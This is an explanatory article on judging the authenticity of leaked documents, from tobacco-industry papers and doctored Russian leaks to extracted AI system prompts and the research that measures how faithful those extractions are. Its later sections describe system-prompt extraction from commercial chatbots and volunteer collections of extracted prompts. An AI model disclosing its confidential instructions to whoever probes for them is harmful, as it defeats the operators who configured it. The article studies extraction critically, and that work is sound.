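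The source turned out to be Merrell Williams, a paralegal. Cummings and Pollay recount that a law firm representing Brown & Williamson hired Williams in 1988 to pick out company papers that could be dangerous in court. The firm laid him off in 1992, but he kept copies of thousands of pages. After he was diagnosed with serious heart disease in 1993, Williams told the firm about the copies, offered to return them and threatened to sue over the stress of reading them. The firm sued him for theft. It had therefore already complained of losing real papers before Glantz received any. Williams's job also explains why the box held so much damaging material.

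Glantz's group added papers from elsewhere. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) lists the group's sources as an anonymous sender, Congress, and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. *Stubbing out the truth* (Glantz, 1996) identifies this officer as S. J. Green, once the company's chief scientist, and adds that Brown & Williamson had itself released some documents to counter press stories. The collection eventually came to 1,381 documents and about 9,000 pages, according to *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025).

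These sources weren't equally independent. If Glantz's copy of a memo matched the copies that Hilts and Waxman had received, that showed only that the sender had posted the same thing to all three. The material from Congress was not fully independent either, because Waxman had read some of the anonymous papers into the Congressional Record. Green's papers and the company's own releases came by other routes, so a forger would have had to match documents that he had probably never seen.

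The company's reaction was even better evidence that the documents were authentic. On 17 May 1994, five days after the box arrived, it obtained subpoenas ordering Waxman and another member of Congress to testify and produce documents, according to a court opinion by Judge Greene. It also subpoenaed a law professor, Richard Daynard, whom it wrongly suspected of having the papers. It learned where they were in January 1995, when a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer told a court that they were in a public library.

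In February Brown & Williamson's lawyer, Barbara Caulfield, went to the UCSF library with investigators, examined the papers, declared them stolen and demanded them back. Weiner (1996), in *The Cigarette Papers*, quotes Glantz as saying that this "resolved any questions we had about the authenticity of the materials". This inference is good, because a company can't claim a document as its property and also call it a fake. Brown & Williamson had not publicly vouched for every page, but it still had the originals and a strong reason to expose any forged page.

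The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published five papers on the documents in July 1995. *Looking through a keyhole* concluded that the companies had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine is addictive. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* reported that scientific merit had played little part in deciding which outside research to fund. According to Glantz, the journal used eight reviewers instead of the usual three. Reviewers can judge whether an article interprets its documents fairly, but they have no special means of telling whether photocopied documents are genuine.

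Meanwhile, Brown & Williamson sued the university. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995), a California superior court temporarily barred the university in February from publishing or displaying the papers. In May the company asked for a longer ban, a receiver to hold the papers, and an order returning them. The university's lawyer argued that the library had only copies, that nothing was missing from the company's files, and that the company was really trying to stop publication of what the papers contained. According to *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*, the superior court ruled on 25 May that the papers should be available to the public, the Court of Appeal refused a restraining order on 23 June, and the California Supreme Court turned the company down on 29 June.

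The library put the first papers online within a day. In the last decision, the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to keep the papers secret while the company appealed. It did not address the merits, although the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *litigation documents* page describes the decision as a rejection of the company's appeal. No court had to decide whether the papers were authentic, because the company's case depended on the papers being its own.

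The leak still troubled some archivists, who spent nearly a month on an email list debating whether repositories should accept material of uncertain provenance. People can also misreport a genuine document. In one popular letter, the actor Sylvester Stallone agreed to use the company's cigarettes on screen. Weiner reports that the deal covered five films for $500,000, while Glantz reports six films for $50,000. At least one account is wrong, but the discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the letter itself.

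### False passages among genuine files

Forgers can make a fake more believable by releasing it alongside real documents. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes one such case. In October 2016, David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page, and someone stole his emails. Two weeks later CyberBerkut, a group that describes itself as pro-Russian activist hackers, posted several of his documents online. The researchers compared these with originals that Satter gave them. Several files showed no visible changes, but one, a report on an investigative journalism project at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty, contained extensive forgeries.

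The original listed 14 articles from the project, and the doctored version listed 24. The forgers also removed references to Radio Liberty and a note about a translator, and changed dates and totals to fit the longer list. Almost all of the ten added articles were real publications, mostly about the wealth of people close to Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The changes made it look as if an American programme had paid for them. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, then cited the document as evidence of "over 20" reports intended to discredit the president.

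A journalist who looked up the added articles would have found nearly all of them, but this would not have exposed the forgery, because the false claim was that the project had commissioned them. CyberBerkut had posted the report as screenshots, which carry none of the original file's metadata. One entry did look odd because it described an article due to appear on 24 or 25 October, after the leak. Citizen Lab could not find any such article and suggests that the forgers either knew of a planned story from surveillance or made it up.

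CyberBerkut had done something similar in November 2015 with documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. It added Navalny's anti-corruption foundation to a budget and a funding strategy. DC Leaks later published the same documents without the additions, so the magazine Foreign Policy could compare the two versions. Citizen Lab confirmed the differences against originals from the foundations' IT staff. The forgers also put a dollar amount in a column meant for dates and left "an" in front of "news sites". Clumsy errors like these are good evidence of forgery, but their absence is only weak evidence against it, because a careful forger avoids them.

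Comparison with another copy exposed both forgeries. Such a comparison is often impossible because the owner of the original may not want to publish it, especially if it is sensitive. The person harmed by a forgery may not have the original. Navalny could say that the foundations had not funded him, but he could not produce their budget.

A company's denial that a leaked document is authentic also needs checking. After hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign in 2017, the campaign quickly said the release contained fakes. Its staff later claimed they had planted some fakes to waste the intruders' time. A company could also plant fakes, or give each employee a slightly different version of a memo to trace leaks. Two copies could then differ even though both came from the company.

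### Why one verified page does not verify the rest

The Satter files show why a reporter who authenticates one document from a release cannot vouch for the others. Checking a random sample helps less than one might expect. If s is the share of documents checked and f is the number of forgeries, then, as long as every check is reliable:

chance of missing every forgery ≈ (1 − s)^f

If a release contains 1,000 documents, ten of them forged, and a newspaper checks 50 at random, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten forgeries. It would have to check about 260 documents to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one document is forged, checking 50 would miss it 95% of the time.

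A forger who wants attention will make the false document the most striking one, and news stories are usually about that document. It is therefore better to verify the exact sentence that supports the conclusion, and the page it is on, than the pages that are easiest to confirm. Finding one forgery doesn't mean the other files are false. For example, the Satter release contained altered documents alongside unaltered ones that were his.

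The Brown & Williamson box was unusual because the company claimed the whole collection as its own. If an AI company demanded that websites remove an anonymous release of files attributed to it, that demand could similarly support their authenticity, although it may cover only some of the files.

### Leaked files from AI companies

Anthropic confirmed that the leaked Claude Code source was its own, but people who reposted the code could have edited their copies. Someone who kept the package that Anthropic released can compare a reposted copy with it, file by file or by hash. For a system prompt quoted from the leak, that comparison is a better check than Anthropic's confirmation.

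The draft blog post that Anthropic had left open to the public was among the company's own files, which is good evidence that it came from Anthropic but not that the company had approved it. If the draft describes the new model as unusually powerful, it shows that someone at Anthropic considered saying so in public, but not that the company's researchers had agreed on the claim.

Confirmations often don't cover a document's exact wording. Meta confirmed in August 2025 that its chatbot content standards were genuine but disowned some of the examples in them. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that the "soul document", a text that a user had extracted from a Claude model, was based on a real document, but did not vouch for every line. If a journalist asks only whether a document is real, a yes may mean only that some such document exists. It is more useful to ask which version the company is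 confirming and whether any passage differs from the company's own copy.

Companies sometimes confirm that a document is authentic without meaning to. When OpenAI argued that its Slack messages about deleting pirated books were confidential, it accepted that the messages were its own, much as Brown & Williamson did with its papers. The judge then ordered OpenAI to produce the messages, and producing them under a court order is better evidence of authenticity than a spokesperson's answer.

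Meta accused New Mexico of cherry-picking the staff emails and messages it filed against the company. That complaint disputes how the messages were selected and assumes they are real. Meta also handed them over in discovery, so there is little doubt about where they came from. The complaint could still be right, because an earlier message in the same thread might change the meaning of a quoted one. When one side in a US court introduces part of a document, the other can require it to include whatever other parts fairness calls for. Meta has the rest of the messages, so its objection would be more convincing if it released any that change the meaning of the quoted ones, as ExxonMobil did when it put its internal papers online. Until then, the objection justifies looking for the full thread but is a poor reason to disbelieve the messages.

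Other vague replies work the same way. "Outdated" implies that the text was once current, or at least a serious draft. "Does not reflect our policies" could describe a genuine document that staff ignored, or one they followed until it leaked. A denial is stronger evidence if it makes a specific claim that could be proven false, such as that no employee of that name exists or that the company never used a product name that appears in the text.

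How much a company's silence reveals about a leaked document depends on how often the company publicly denies fakes and genuine documents. Suppose a reader thinks a leaked memo is as likely to be genuine as fake. If the company stays silent about 20% of fakes and 90% of genuine documents, its silence raises the chance that the memo is genuine from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If it stays silent about 90% of fakes and 95% of genuine documents, the chance rises only to about 51%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for any AI company. Most companies have little reason to answer an anonymous post that few people have read, so their silence about one means very little. Silence means more after a major newspaper has sent the company the exact text and given it time to check.

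## Testing whether an extracted system prompt is accurate

An extracted prompt can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it, because the model may have made it up. Text taken from shipped software doesn't have this problem, so the tests below matter mainly for text extracted from a running model.

### Copying, paraphrase, omission and confabulation

The software behind a chatbot places the system prompt in front of the user's message, and the model processes both as one text. The model can therefore copy out the system prompt, and current models copy well. But its answer can also reflect its training, which has taught it how AI assistants usually describe themselves and has often taught it to keep its instructions private.

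Suppose the shop assistant's real instruction is "Do not mention X unless the customer asks about X by name." The assistant may copy this sentence exactly. It may paraphrase it as "I avoid discussing other retailers", which sounds similar but covers every competitor. It may omit the exception, which makes the rule stricter. Or it may confabulate a rule that a shop's assistant might plausibly have, such as "Always recommend our own brand first". All of these would sound fluent and confident, and one answer can mix them, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which sentences are copies.

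Fidelity depends on how much of the true text an extraction contains and how little it adds or changes. Several common tests measure only how much of the true text it contains.

### The consistency test

Outsiders rarely have the original system prompt, so they compare extractions with each other. They assume that agreement between repeated extractions indicates a real source text, because a model that invents its instructions will probably invent something different each time. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this idea on prompts they already knew.

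They took 853 prompts from three collections, gave them to 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, and compared each extraction with the real prompt. An extraction counted as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order:

share recovered = length of the longest common subsequence / number of tokens in the real prompt

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A stricter measure, the exact match, required every sentence of the real prompt to appear word for word. On average, 87.5% of the extractions from GPT-3.5 were approximate matches, but only 46.7% were exact. Some of the difference is harmless, since even a changed capital letter prevents an exact match.

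An outsider can't calculate either figure without the real prompt, so Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate how much of the prompt an extraction recovered. They trained it on 16,000 examples from prompts they knew, each consisting of one extraction and the others from the same prompt. They then used it on new prompts and trusted extractions with an estimate of 90% or more. The method's precision, meaning the share of trusted extractions that were approximate matches, was above 90% on all three collections for every model they charted except a small one, Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

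These are good results, but an approximate match can still get a rule wrong. One prompt included an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was "greater than or equal to 0.5", and the extraction had "greater than 0.5". The extraction was missing three of the 33 tokens, so it scored 90.9% and passed, even though its rule no longer labels 0.5 "Good". Another prompt included an instruction to give a one-letter verdict on three statements. The extraction scored 90.7%, but it described an instruction to write a program that would give the verdict.

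Text added by the model also doesn't lower the score. One extraction scored 100% although it contained two extra sentences that the model had picked up from the researchers' question. Those sentences were easy to spot, but an invented rule about competitors would not be.

The test prompts were also short. One of the three collections left out anything longer than 256 tokens, while commercial products' prompts can run to thousands. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one extraction method on prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Fidelity fell gradually on all five measures as the prompts became longer and more structured.

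Zhang and colleagues also always gave the model a prompt, and most extractions recovered it, so a typical extraction was probably accurate before anyone tested it. Precision depends heavily on the share of extractions that are accurate to begin with. Suppose a consistency test passes 90% of accurate extractions and 10% of inaccurate ones. If 87% of all extractions are accurate, about 98% of those that pass will be accurate. If 30% are accurate, about 79% of those that pass will be, and if 5% are, about 32% will be. These pass rates are invented, but Alpaca-7B's results fit the pattern, since it also had the lowest rate of approximate matches of the 11 models, at 68%.

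Zhang and colleagues checked one commercial product in this way. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, had posted a version of Claude 3's system prompt dated 4 March 2024. The researchers' extractions, made about nine days later, agreed with each other but consistently lacked three sentences from the posted version and included one that wasn't in it. All three missing sentences dealt with contentious matters such as stereotyping. The researchers thought Anthropic had plausibly changed the prompt in between. If so, the extraction was a better record of the prompt on the day it was made than the published text. But the model may instead have omitted the same three sentences every time, and a consistency test can't distinguish that from a change to the prompt.

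Extracted prompts that agree only in general meaning are weaker evidence of accuracy than ones that agree in wording. Zhang and colleagues also reported consistent prompts from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. All four texts they printed describe a large language model from Google that is still in development and can write, translate and answer questions. But only two include a promise to follow the user's instructions, and only one ends by asking for feedback. Bard could have produced all four from what it had learned in training about how to introduce itself, without any system prompt containing those words.

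### Forty-one models, all counted as successes

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser consistency test to 41 commercial models in January 2026 and reported extracting a system prompt from every one. The test compared texts by meaning, not wording. A separate model converted each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and the similarity of two texts was the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The consistency score averaged the similarity between answers to the same question and the similarity between answers to different questions. A score of at least 0.7 counted as success.

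The 100% success rate depends on that cut-off, which the researchers chose after examining the scores of successful and failed attempts. A cut-off of 0.75 would have passed 37 models, 0.80 would have passed 30, and 0.85 only 19.

An extracted prompt could also pass without being a verbatim copy. Zheng and colleagues rated only one result (2%), from xAI's Grok, as verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases with specific rules. The remaining 68%, from 28 models, gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

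Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. Five of them named OpenAI at least once, and a model from the Chinese company Baidu named "OpenCore AI". Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained output from other companies' models. The consistency test did not catch these errors. StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its maker, depending on how the researchers asked. It still passed with a score of 0.77 because its other answers were similar enough to each other.

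To find out whether consistent texts were also accurate, Zheng and colleagues compared some of them with a text they could treat as real.

| Model or product | Text used for comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A helper model within Claude Code | Instructions read out of the shipped software | 0.94 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant | Its public source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming assistant | Its public source code | 0.671 |
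| Grok 4.1 Fast | The prompt xAI had published | 0.89 |
| Four leading models, on average | Prompts the researchers had supplied | 0.719 |

The results for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Grok are encouraging. But Grok was the only model in the main experiment with a verbatim result, so its score is weak evidence about the other 40. The extraction from Codex CLI, whose instructions anyone can read, did much worse than the one from Gemini CLI, and without the code nobody would have known which of the two to trust.

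The researchers support the consistency test mainly with a correlation of r = 0.94 between the consistency score and the similarity to the real prompt, measured in the experiments with supplied prompts. (The Claude Code similarity is the same number by coincidence.) A high correlation means that two numbers rise and fall together, but they can still be far apart. If consistency went from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 while similarity went from 0.5 to 0.55 to 0.6, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the best extraction reached a similarity of only 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5's answers in the main experiment had a consistency score of 0.874, but when the researchers gave it a known prompt, the extraction reached a similarity of only 0.600.

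The supplied prompts were also not independent of the extractions, because Zheng and colleagues built them from what the models had said about themselves in the main experiment. The prompts therefore contained headings such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, followed by lists of things to refuse. A model that ignored the supplied prompt and described its training would have scored fairly well. The researchers acknowledge the main limitation, which is that for models without a public prompt, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

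### Whether there was a prompt to extract

Zheng and colleagues questioned most of the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one programming interface, rather than through finished chatbots. A firm that builds a product on a model this way normally writes the system prompt itself. If it sends none, the model may receive only the user's question, so these models may have had no system prompt to reveal.

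Providers can add instructions of their own even then, and Grok's result suggests that xAI did, because the extraction reproduced the tagged policy section of xAI's published prompt. The evidence for the other models is much weaker. Twenty-nine of the 41 were models whose weights anyone can download, or community versions of such models. A company that hosts one of these has less reason to write instructions for it than the maker of a consumer chatbot does.

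Claude Opus 4.5 at first described its principles but denied having a verbatim document. Zheng and colleagues recorded this as a partial result and later counted the model as a success. The denial may have been correct, since Anthropic says that updates to its published prompts don't apply to the API. Another 11 models named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to tell its own model that a rival made it, so that part of the text almost certainly came from training rather than a system prompt.

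Zheng and colleagues analysed the 41 texts together with five from Claude Code and found that 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% gave helpfulness as a goal and 89% stressed truthfulness. They conclude that companies have almost universally adopted the "helpful, honest, harmless" framework, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021. But many developers train models on these aims, and a model trained that way will probably mention them when asked about its guidelines, whether or not its system prompt does. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what companies write in their prompts, though they are good evidence of how models describe themselves.

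The paper's example of a successful extraction has the same weakness. An unnamed model gives two answers, both saying that company Y made it, that it tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. The similarity between the answers is 0.891, about the same as between Grok's extracted prompt and its real one. Nearly any commercial assistant could give both answers without a system prompt.

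As a further check, Zheng and colleagues report that the extracted texts have the structure one would expect of commercial prompts. In their summary, 91% explicitly state priorities, such as ranking the system's instructions above the user's, but their results for each model show a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41. The ranking comes from published work on training models to obey it, so a model could describe it from training even if its prompt doesn't contain it.

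Omissions are even harder to interpret. Only 20% of the texts banned sexual material involving children, and 46% banned writing malware. Zheng and colleagues infer that many providers lack comprehensive safety policies, though they say the 20% is probably too low because the wording varied. But a company can also enforce such bans through training and filters without writing them in a prompt, and a model that paraphrases its guidelines may leave out the most obvious ones.

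As a control, someone who runs a model on their own computer can give it an empty system prompt and ask about its instructions. Whatever it outputs must come from training or from default text in the model's files. If a commercial service built on that model produces the same output, that output is no evidence that the service has a prompt.

### When similarity scores mislead

Even when the real prompt is available, a similarity score can rank a false copy above a true one. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real instruction tells an AI agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise scheduled events. One altered version says the agent "must refuse" to do each of these things. Another keeps the meaning but uses a tagged format and different words, telling the agent to retrieve future appointments and give a short overview of the user's schedule.

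| Version | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the instruction | 84.00 | 96.72 |
| Restates it faithfully in other words | 27.27 | 86.53 |

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, as Zhang and colleagues' measure does, but also lowers the score for extra text. The real instruction has 22 tokens if "user's" counts as two, and the reversed one has 28. They share 21 tokens in the same order, everything except "should". The score is then:

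ROUGE-L = 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84

Zhang and colleagues' measure does not penalize extra text, so the reversed instruction would score 21/22, or about 95%, and count as a successful extraction, even though the words "refuse to" reverse what the sentence requires. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, narrows the gap between the two versions but still scores the false one higher.

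Li and colleagues recommend scoring the similarity of whole sentences and measuring how many important keywords from the real prompt appear in the extraction. This is an improvement, but their own examples show that these measures can mislead too. One real prompt set up a warehouse bot that checks stock and reorders goods when stock is low and demand is high. The best extraction scored 85 for sentence similarity and 100 for keywords, although it added duties that the prompt never mentioned, including supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. Another method extracted only a blank report form and a note that the bot lacked the requested information. This scored 43 for keywords but 83 for sentence similarity, almost as high as the best extraction.

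Li and colleagues wanted to compare extraction methods, and averages over a whole text are reasonable for that, but they are a poor way to verify one line. A reader who wants to know whether a shop's assistant is instructed to hide competitor X should compare that sentence across every extraction and check whether the negations, exceptions and conditions are the same. A 95% match for the rest of the prompt adds little evidence that this sentence is accurate.

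### The "soul document"

The best-known confirmed extraction from a chatbot recovered a document that was not a system prompt. In November 2025 Richard Weiss asked the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, and the answer sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Weiss as saying that Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to invent sections at the start of their system message. The obvious explanation was therefore that the model had made this one up. But when Weiss regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one dropped parenthetical remark. The whole document was about 14,000 tokens long.

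Such close agreement over a long and unusual text is much stronger evidence than the agreement Zheng and colleagues measured. Any assistant might say that it tries to be helpful, but a model is very unlikely to invent the same long passage ten times almost word for word. The ten responses were not fully independent, though, because Weiss regenerated them within one conversation, and anything earlier in it could have influenced them all. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Reddit users also got snippets with identical wording, which rules out an accident of Weiss's conversation. The model could still have learned a mistake in training, however, and it would have given every user the same one.

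Willison had seen the document earlier but did not write about it until Anthropic confirmed it. In confirming it, Askell also said that Anthropic had trained Claude on the underlying document. She wrote that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful", without identifying the inaccurate passages.

The extracted text was thus largely accurate, but the model had mislabeled it as a system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss concluded that the text was stored in compressed form in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that Anthropic did not supply it as a prompt during chats. A reader who trusted the model's label would have reported a 14,000-token system prompt that Anthropic had never used. The source of the text also affects accuracy, because a model can copy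 a system prompt from its input but has to reconstruct a training document from memory.

In January 2026 Anthropic released the official version of the document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it is over 35,000 tokens long, which makes it two and a half times as long as the extraction and more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

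The constitution is an imperfect ground truth for Weiss's text, because Opus 4.5 had learned an earlier version and Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document. If a passage appears in the constitution but not in the extraction, Anthropic may have added it later or the model may have failed to reproduce it. If a passage appears only in the extraction, Anthropic may have deleted it or the model may have invented it. Only the matching passages are informative. They are strong evidence that those parts of the extraction are accurate, because Anthropic published the constitution after the extraction and the model could not have copied from it.

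According to The Decoder, the extracted text lets operators, the businesses that build on Claude, adjust behaviours including how Claude handles explicit content. After the constitution came out, some readers concluded that Claude had invented this example, because the constitution lacked it and Anthropic's terms of use appeared to forbid such content. They may be right, but Anthropic could also have cut the example while revising. The version that Opus 4.5 learned would show which explanation is correct.

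Anthropic's training methods make false memories plausible. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training material, including conversations where it might be relevant and rankings of possible answers. If Anthropic used the earlier version in the same way, Opus 4.5 learned from both the document and many texts about it, and the model's reconstruction may mix them. Repeating the extraction would not reveal this, since a blended memory can be just as stable as an exact one.

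### Ranking the checks

The available checks differ a lot in strength. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Shipped code. A reader can quote the instructions directly. The quotation should give the version number, because the next update may change the text, and the company's servers may add instructions that the installed program doesn't contain.

2. A published prompt. The company vouches for the exact wording, but only for one product on one date. A difference between the published and extracted texts may be an error in the extraction, a later edit or a different version of the product. Matched pairs of published and leaked prompts are therefore most useful when both have dates.

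3. A company's confirmation. This is better than any number of repetitions, because the company has the original and the person who made the extraction doesn't. It is weaker than publication because, as with leaked memos, it rarely covers each line. With an extraction, a journalist should also ask whether the text belongs to the system prompt or to training material.

4. Independent repetition. Several people should obtain the text from separate accounts, in new conversations and on different days. Identical wording in an unusual passage counts for much more than general agreement about helpfulness and safety. Repetition makes a one-off invention unlikely, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

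5. A single output. One chat shows that the model can produce these words, and nothing more about their source. It is a reason to look for better evidence, and a news report that relies on it alone should not call the text the company's system prompt.

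## What collections of leaked system prompts contain and miss

Claims about AI companies in general usually rest on collections of prompts that volunteers keep on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone who uses a collection depends on the volunteers' decisions about what to capture, how to check it and what to record. The volunteers call these texts leaks, although most are extracted prompts.

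### Who collects the prompts

A small number of people do most of the collecting. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, ranked the collections in July 2025 by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Ásgeir Thor Johnson's system_prompts_leaks then had 7,500. It has since reached about 68,000 but has only 25 contributors, according to Beam's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, a statistics page on a site that tracks AI software. Beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S* lists Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonym, as the only maintainer of CL4R1T4S, which has 26,000 stars.

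Some volunteers want to expose what companies hide. Pliny argues in *CL4R1T4S* that hidden instructions can affect how the public sees the world, and that a user who hasn't read them is "talking to a shadow-puppet". Others also have a commercial interest. AI System Prompts Collection's *Security Notice* advertises a partnership with ZeroLeaks, a firm that sells security audits to AI start-ups. Either motive is a reason to favour famous products. The description of Johnson's collection begins with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

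The collections record little about provenance. Pliny asks contributors for the model's name and the date of extraction "if known", and makes notes optional. *Full system prompts* also requires the extraction method. *System Prompt Open*, a gallery of 45 texts extracted with Zheng and colleagues' software, gives each text a consistency score. None of the three requires contributors to state which tools were switched on, what kind of account they used, or whether they edited the text.

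Volunteers sometimes edit the prompts they publish. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), a commentary on one extracted prompt, ends with an update about a new version that Johnson had posted, cleaned up to make it more "human-readable". These edits help readers, but anyone who later compares the text with another copy may mistake the volunteer's changes for the company's.

Johnson keeps the extraction methods private for fear that companies would block them, so nobody else can repeat the work exactly. When a reader asked how to trust the texts, Johnson suggested asking the model whether parts of a text are correct, then asking about passages that are not in it. Johnson also suggested checking whether the text makes sense as a whole and searching the web for others who had extracted the same words. Each text had come out identically many times in fresh conversations, Johnson said, but Johnson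 conceded that nobody could be sure all of them were completely correct.

The most useful of these checks is asking about invented passages, because a model that agrees with everything will agree with those too. Without that control, a model's agreement is weak evidence. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, called a leaked Claude prompt "almost certainly authentic" and quoted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as confirming that the text was very similar to its own system prompt. The model may have been right, but it gave that answer just after reading the text.

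### What 407 prompts contain

In June and July 2026, Patsakis and colleagues merged four collections, including Johnson's and Pliny's, into a set of 407 files from 62 companies. Only 31 of the files were prompts published by their company, all from Anthropic. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each company's files and found 29 groups of near-copies, covering 66 files. Counting each group once leaves 370 different documents. The 341 files outside these groups had no copy in another collection, so a reader cannot check them against a second capture.

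The researchers then split the prompts into paragraph-sized blocks, used a program to assign each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best, and counted the words. To test the program, they checked six blocks from each category.

| Category | Share of words | Correct labels out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% | 4 |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 |
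| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 |
| Defence against hostile instructions | 0.2% | 5 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 |

The program labelled 35 of the 48 blocks correctly, a precision of 73%. That figure weights every category equally, although one category contains more than half of the words. Weighting by share of words gives about 65%. With only six blocks per category, a result of four correct is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The researchers also scored the blocks automatically, without an independent human coder.

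If a third of the text labelled "tools and protocol" belongs elsewhere, the category shrinks from 58% to about 39%, not counting any tool text that the program put under other headings. It would still be the largest category by a wide margin. So prompts probably contain more about tools than about any other subject, but tools may not take up most of the text.

The 5.4% figure for safety is probably too low, because the program classifies each paragraph only by its dominant purpose. Lin and colleagues discuss an instruction to store a user's preferences with a memory tool but never to store private information. Their auditors would count the second half as a privacy safeguard, but Patsakis and colleagues' program would assign the whole paragraph to a single category, probably tools or memory.

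The averages also combine different types of document. More than 80% of the words in prompts for coding assistants and autonomous agents concern tools. One researcher read every file and classed the general stance of 152 of the 155 chat prompts, and none of the 108 coding prompts, as cautious or truth-seeking. A reader would therefore learn much more about a company's values from its chatbot's prompt than from its coding assistant's, and the overall 5.4% does not show this difference.

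### Published and extracted versions of the same prompt

Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts that Anthropic published for five Claude models with versions that volunteers had extracted. They measured how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt appeared word for word in the extracted one.

| Model | Published words | Extracted words | Published sequences that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
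| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Changing a single word breaks up to five sequences, so this measure falls quickly when two texts differ in scattered words. If a fraction e of the words differ at random, then:

share of sequences that reappear ≈ (1 − e)⁵

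With e = 5%, the share is 77%. The 76% for Opus 4.7 could therefore mean that about one word in twenty differs throughout, or that a quarter of the published text is missing from the extraction. The percentage alone doesn't show which, and someone looking for a particular line would need to know. The 38% for Sonnet 4.6 would mean that more than one word in six differs, or that whole sections are missing. Patsakis and colleagues call it an outlier.

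Four of the five results are good evidence that volunteers captured real instructions. But the published text can only confirm the part of an extracted prompt that matches it, which averages about 2,300 words, or 12% of the prompt. The rest has no official counterpart.

Most of this additional text concerns tools. About 530 words (17.1%) of the published prompts are about tools and protocol, compared with about 11,600 words (57.2%) of the extracted ones. The difference accounts for roughly two thirds of the 17,000 extra words. The volunteers presumably captured chats with web search and other tools, whose prompts Anthropic doesn't publish. Collections also differ in what they keep. Lin and colleagues found that the Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters in one collection and 237,000 in another, because the second included the full tool definitions.

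Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published text and only 8.9% of the extracted text, but the extracted text has more words on safety, about 1,800 compared with about 1,060. The share is smaller because the tool instructions are so long. A model needs the name and format of everything it can send to a tool, whereas a company can forbid help with nuclear weapons in one sentence, as Anthropic did in the Claude 4 prompt quoted in Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The percentages therefore don't show that Anthropic emphasises safety in public and cares mostly about tools in private. Neumann and colleagues likewise warn against treating length as a sign of priority.

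Neither version's proportions measure Anthropic's priorities. Readers can be misled by taking the published prompt for everything Claude receives, since it leaves out most of the instructions about tools, or by treating word counts in the extracted prompt as a ranking. Patsakis and colleagues' conclusion that prompts resemble configuration files also depends partly on what the volunteers included. If they had left out tool definitions, safety text would have made up a larger share of the collection.

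All five pairs come from Anthropic. None of the four collections contains a comparable archive from another company, so it is unknown whether other companies' published and extracted prompts would differ in the same way.

### Why leaked histories change so much

Some collections contain successive prompts for the same product, but these may not be a reliable history of the company's policy. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed between consecutive versions. In Anthropic's published archive, the average change was 1,319 words per release for the Sonnet models and 1,424 for the Opus models. In Pliny's collection, the average change from one Claude prompt to the next was 15,049 words, more than ten times as much.

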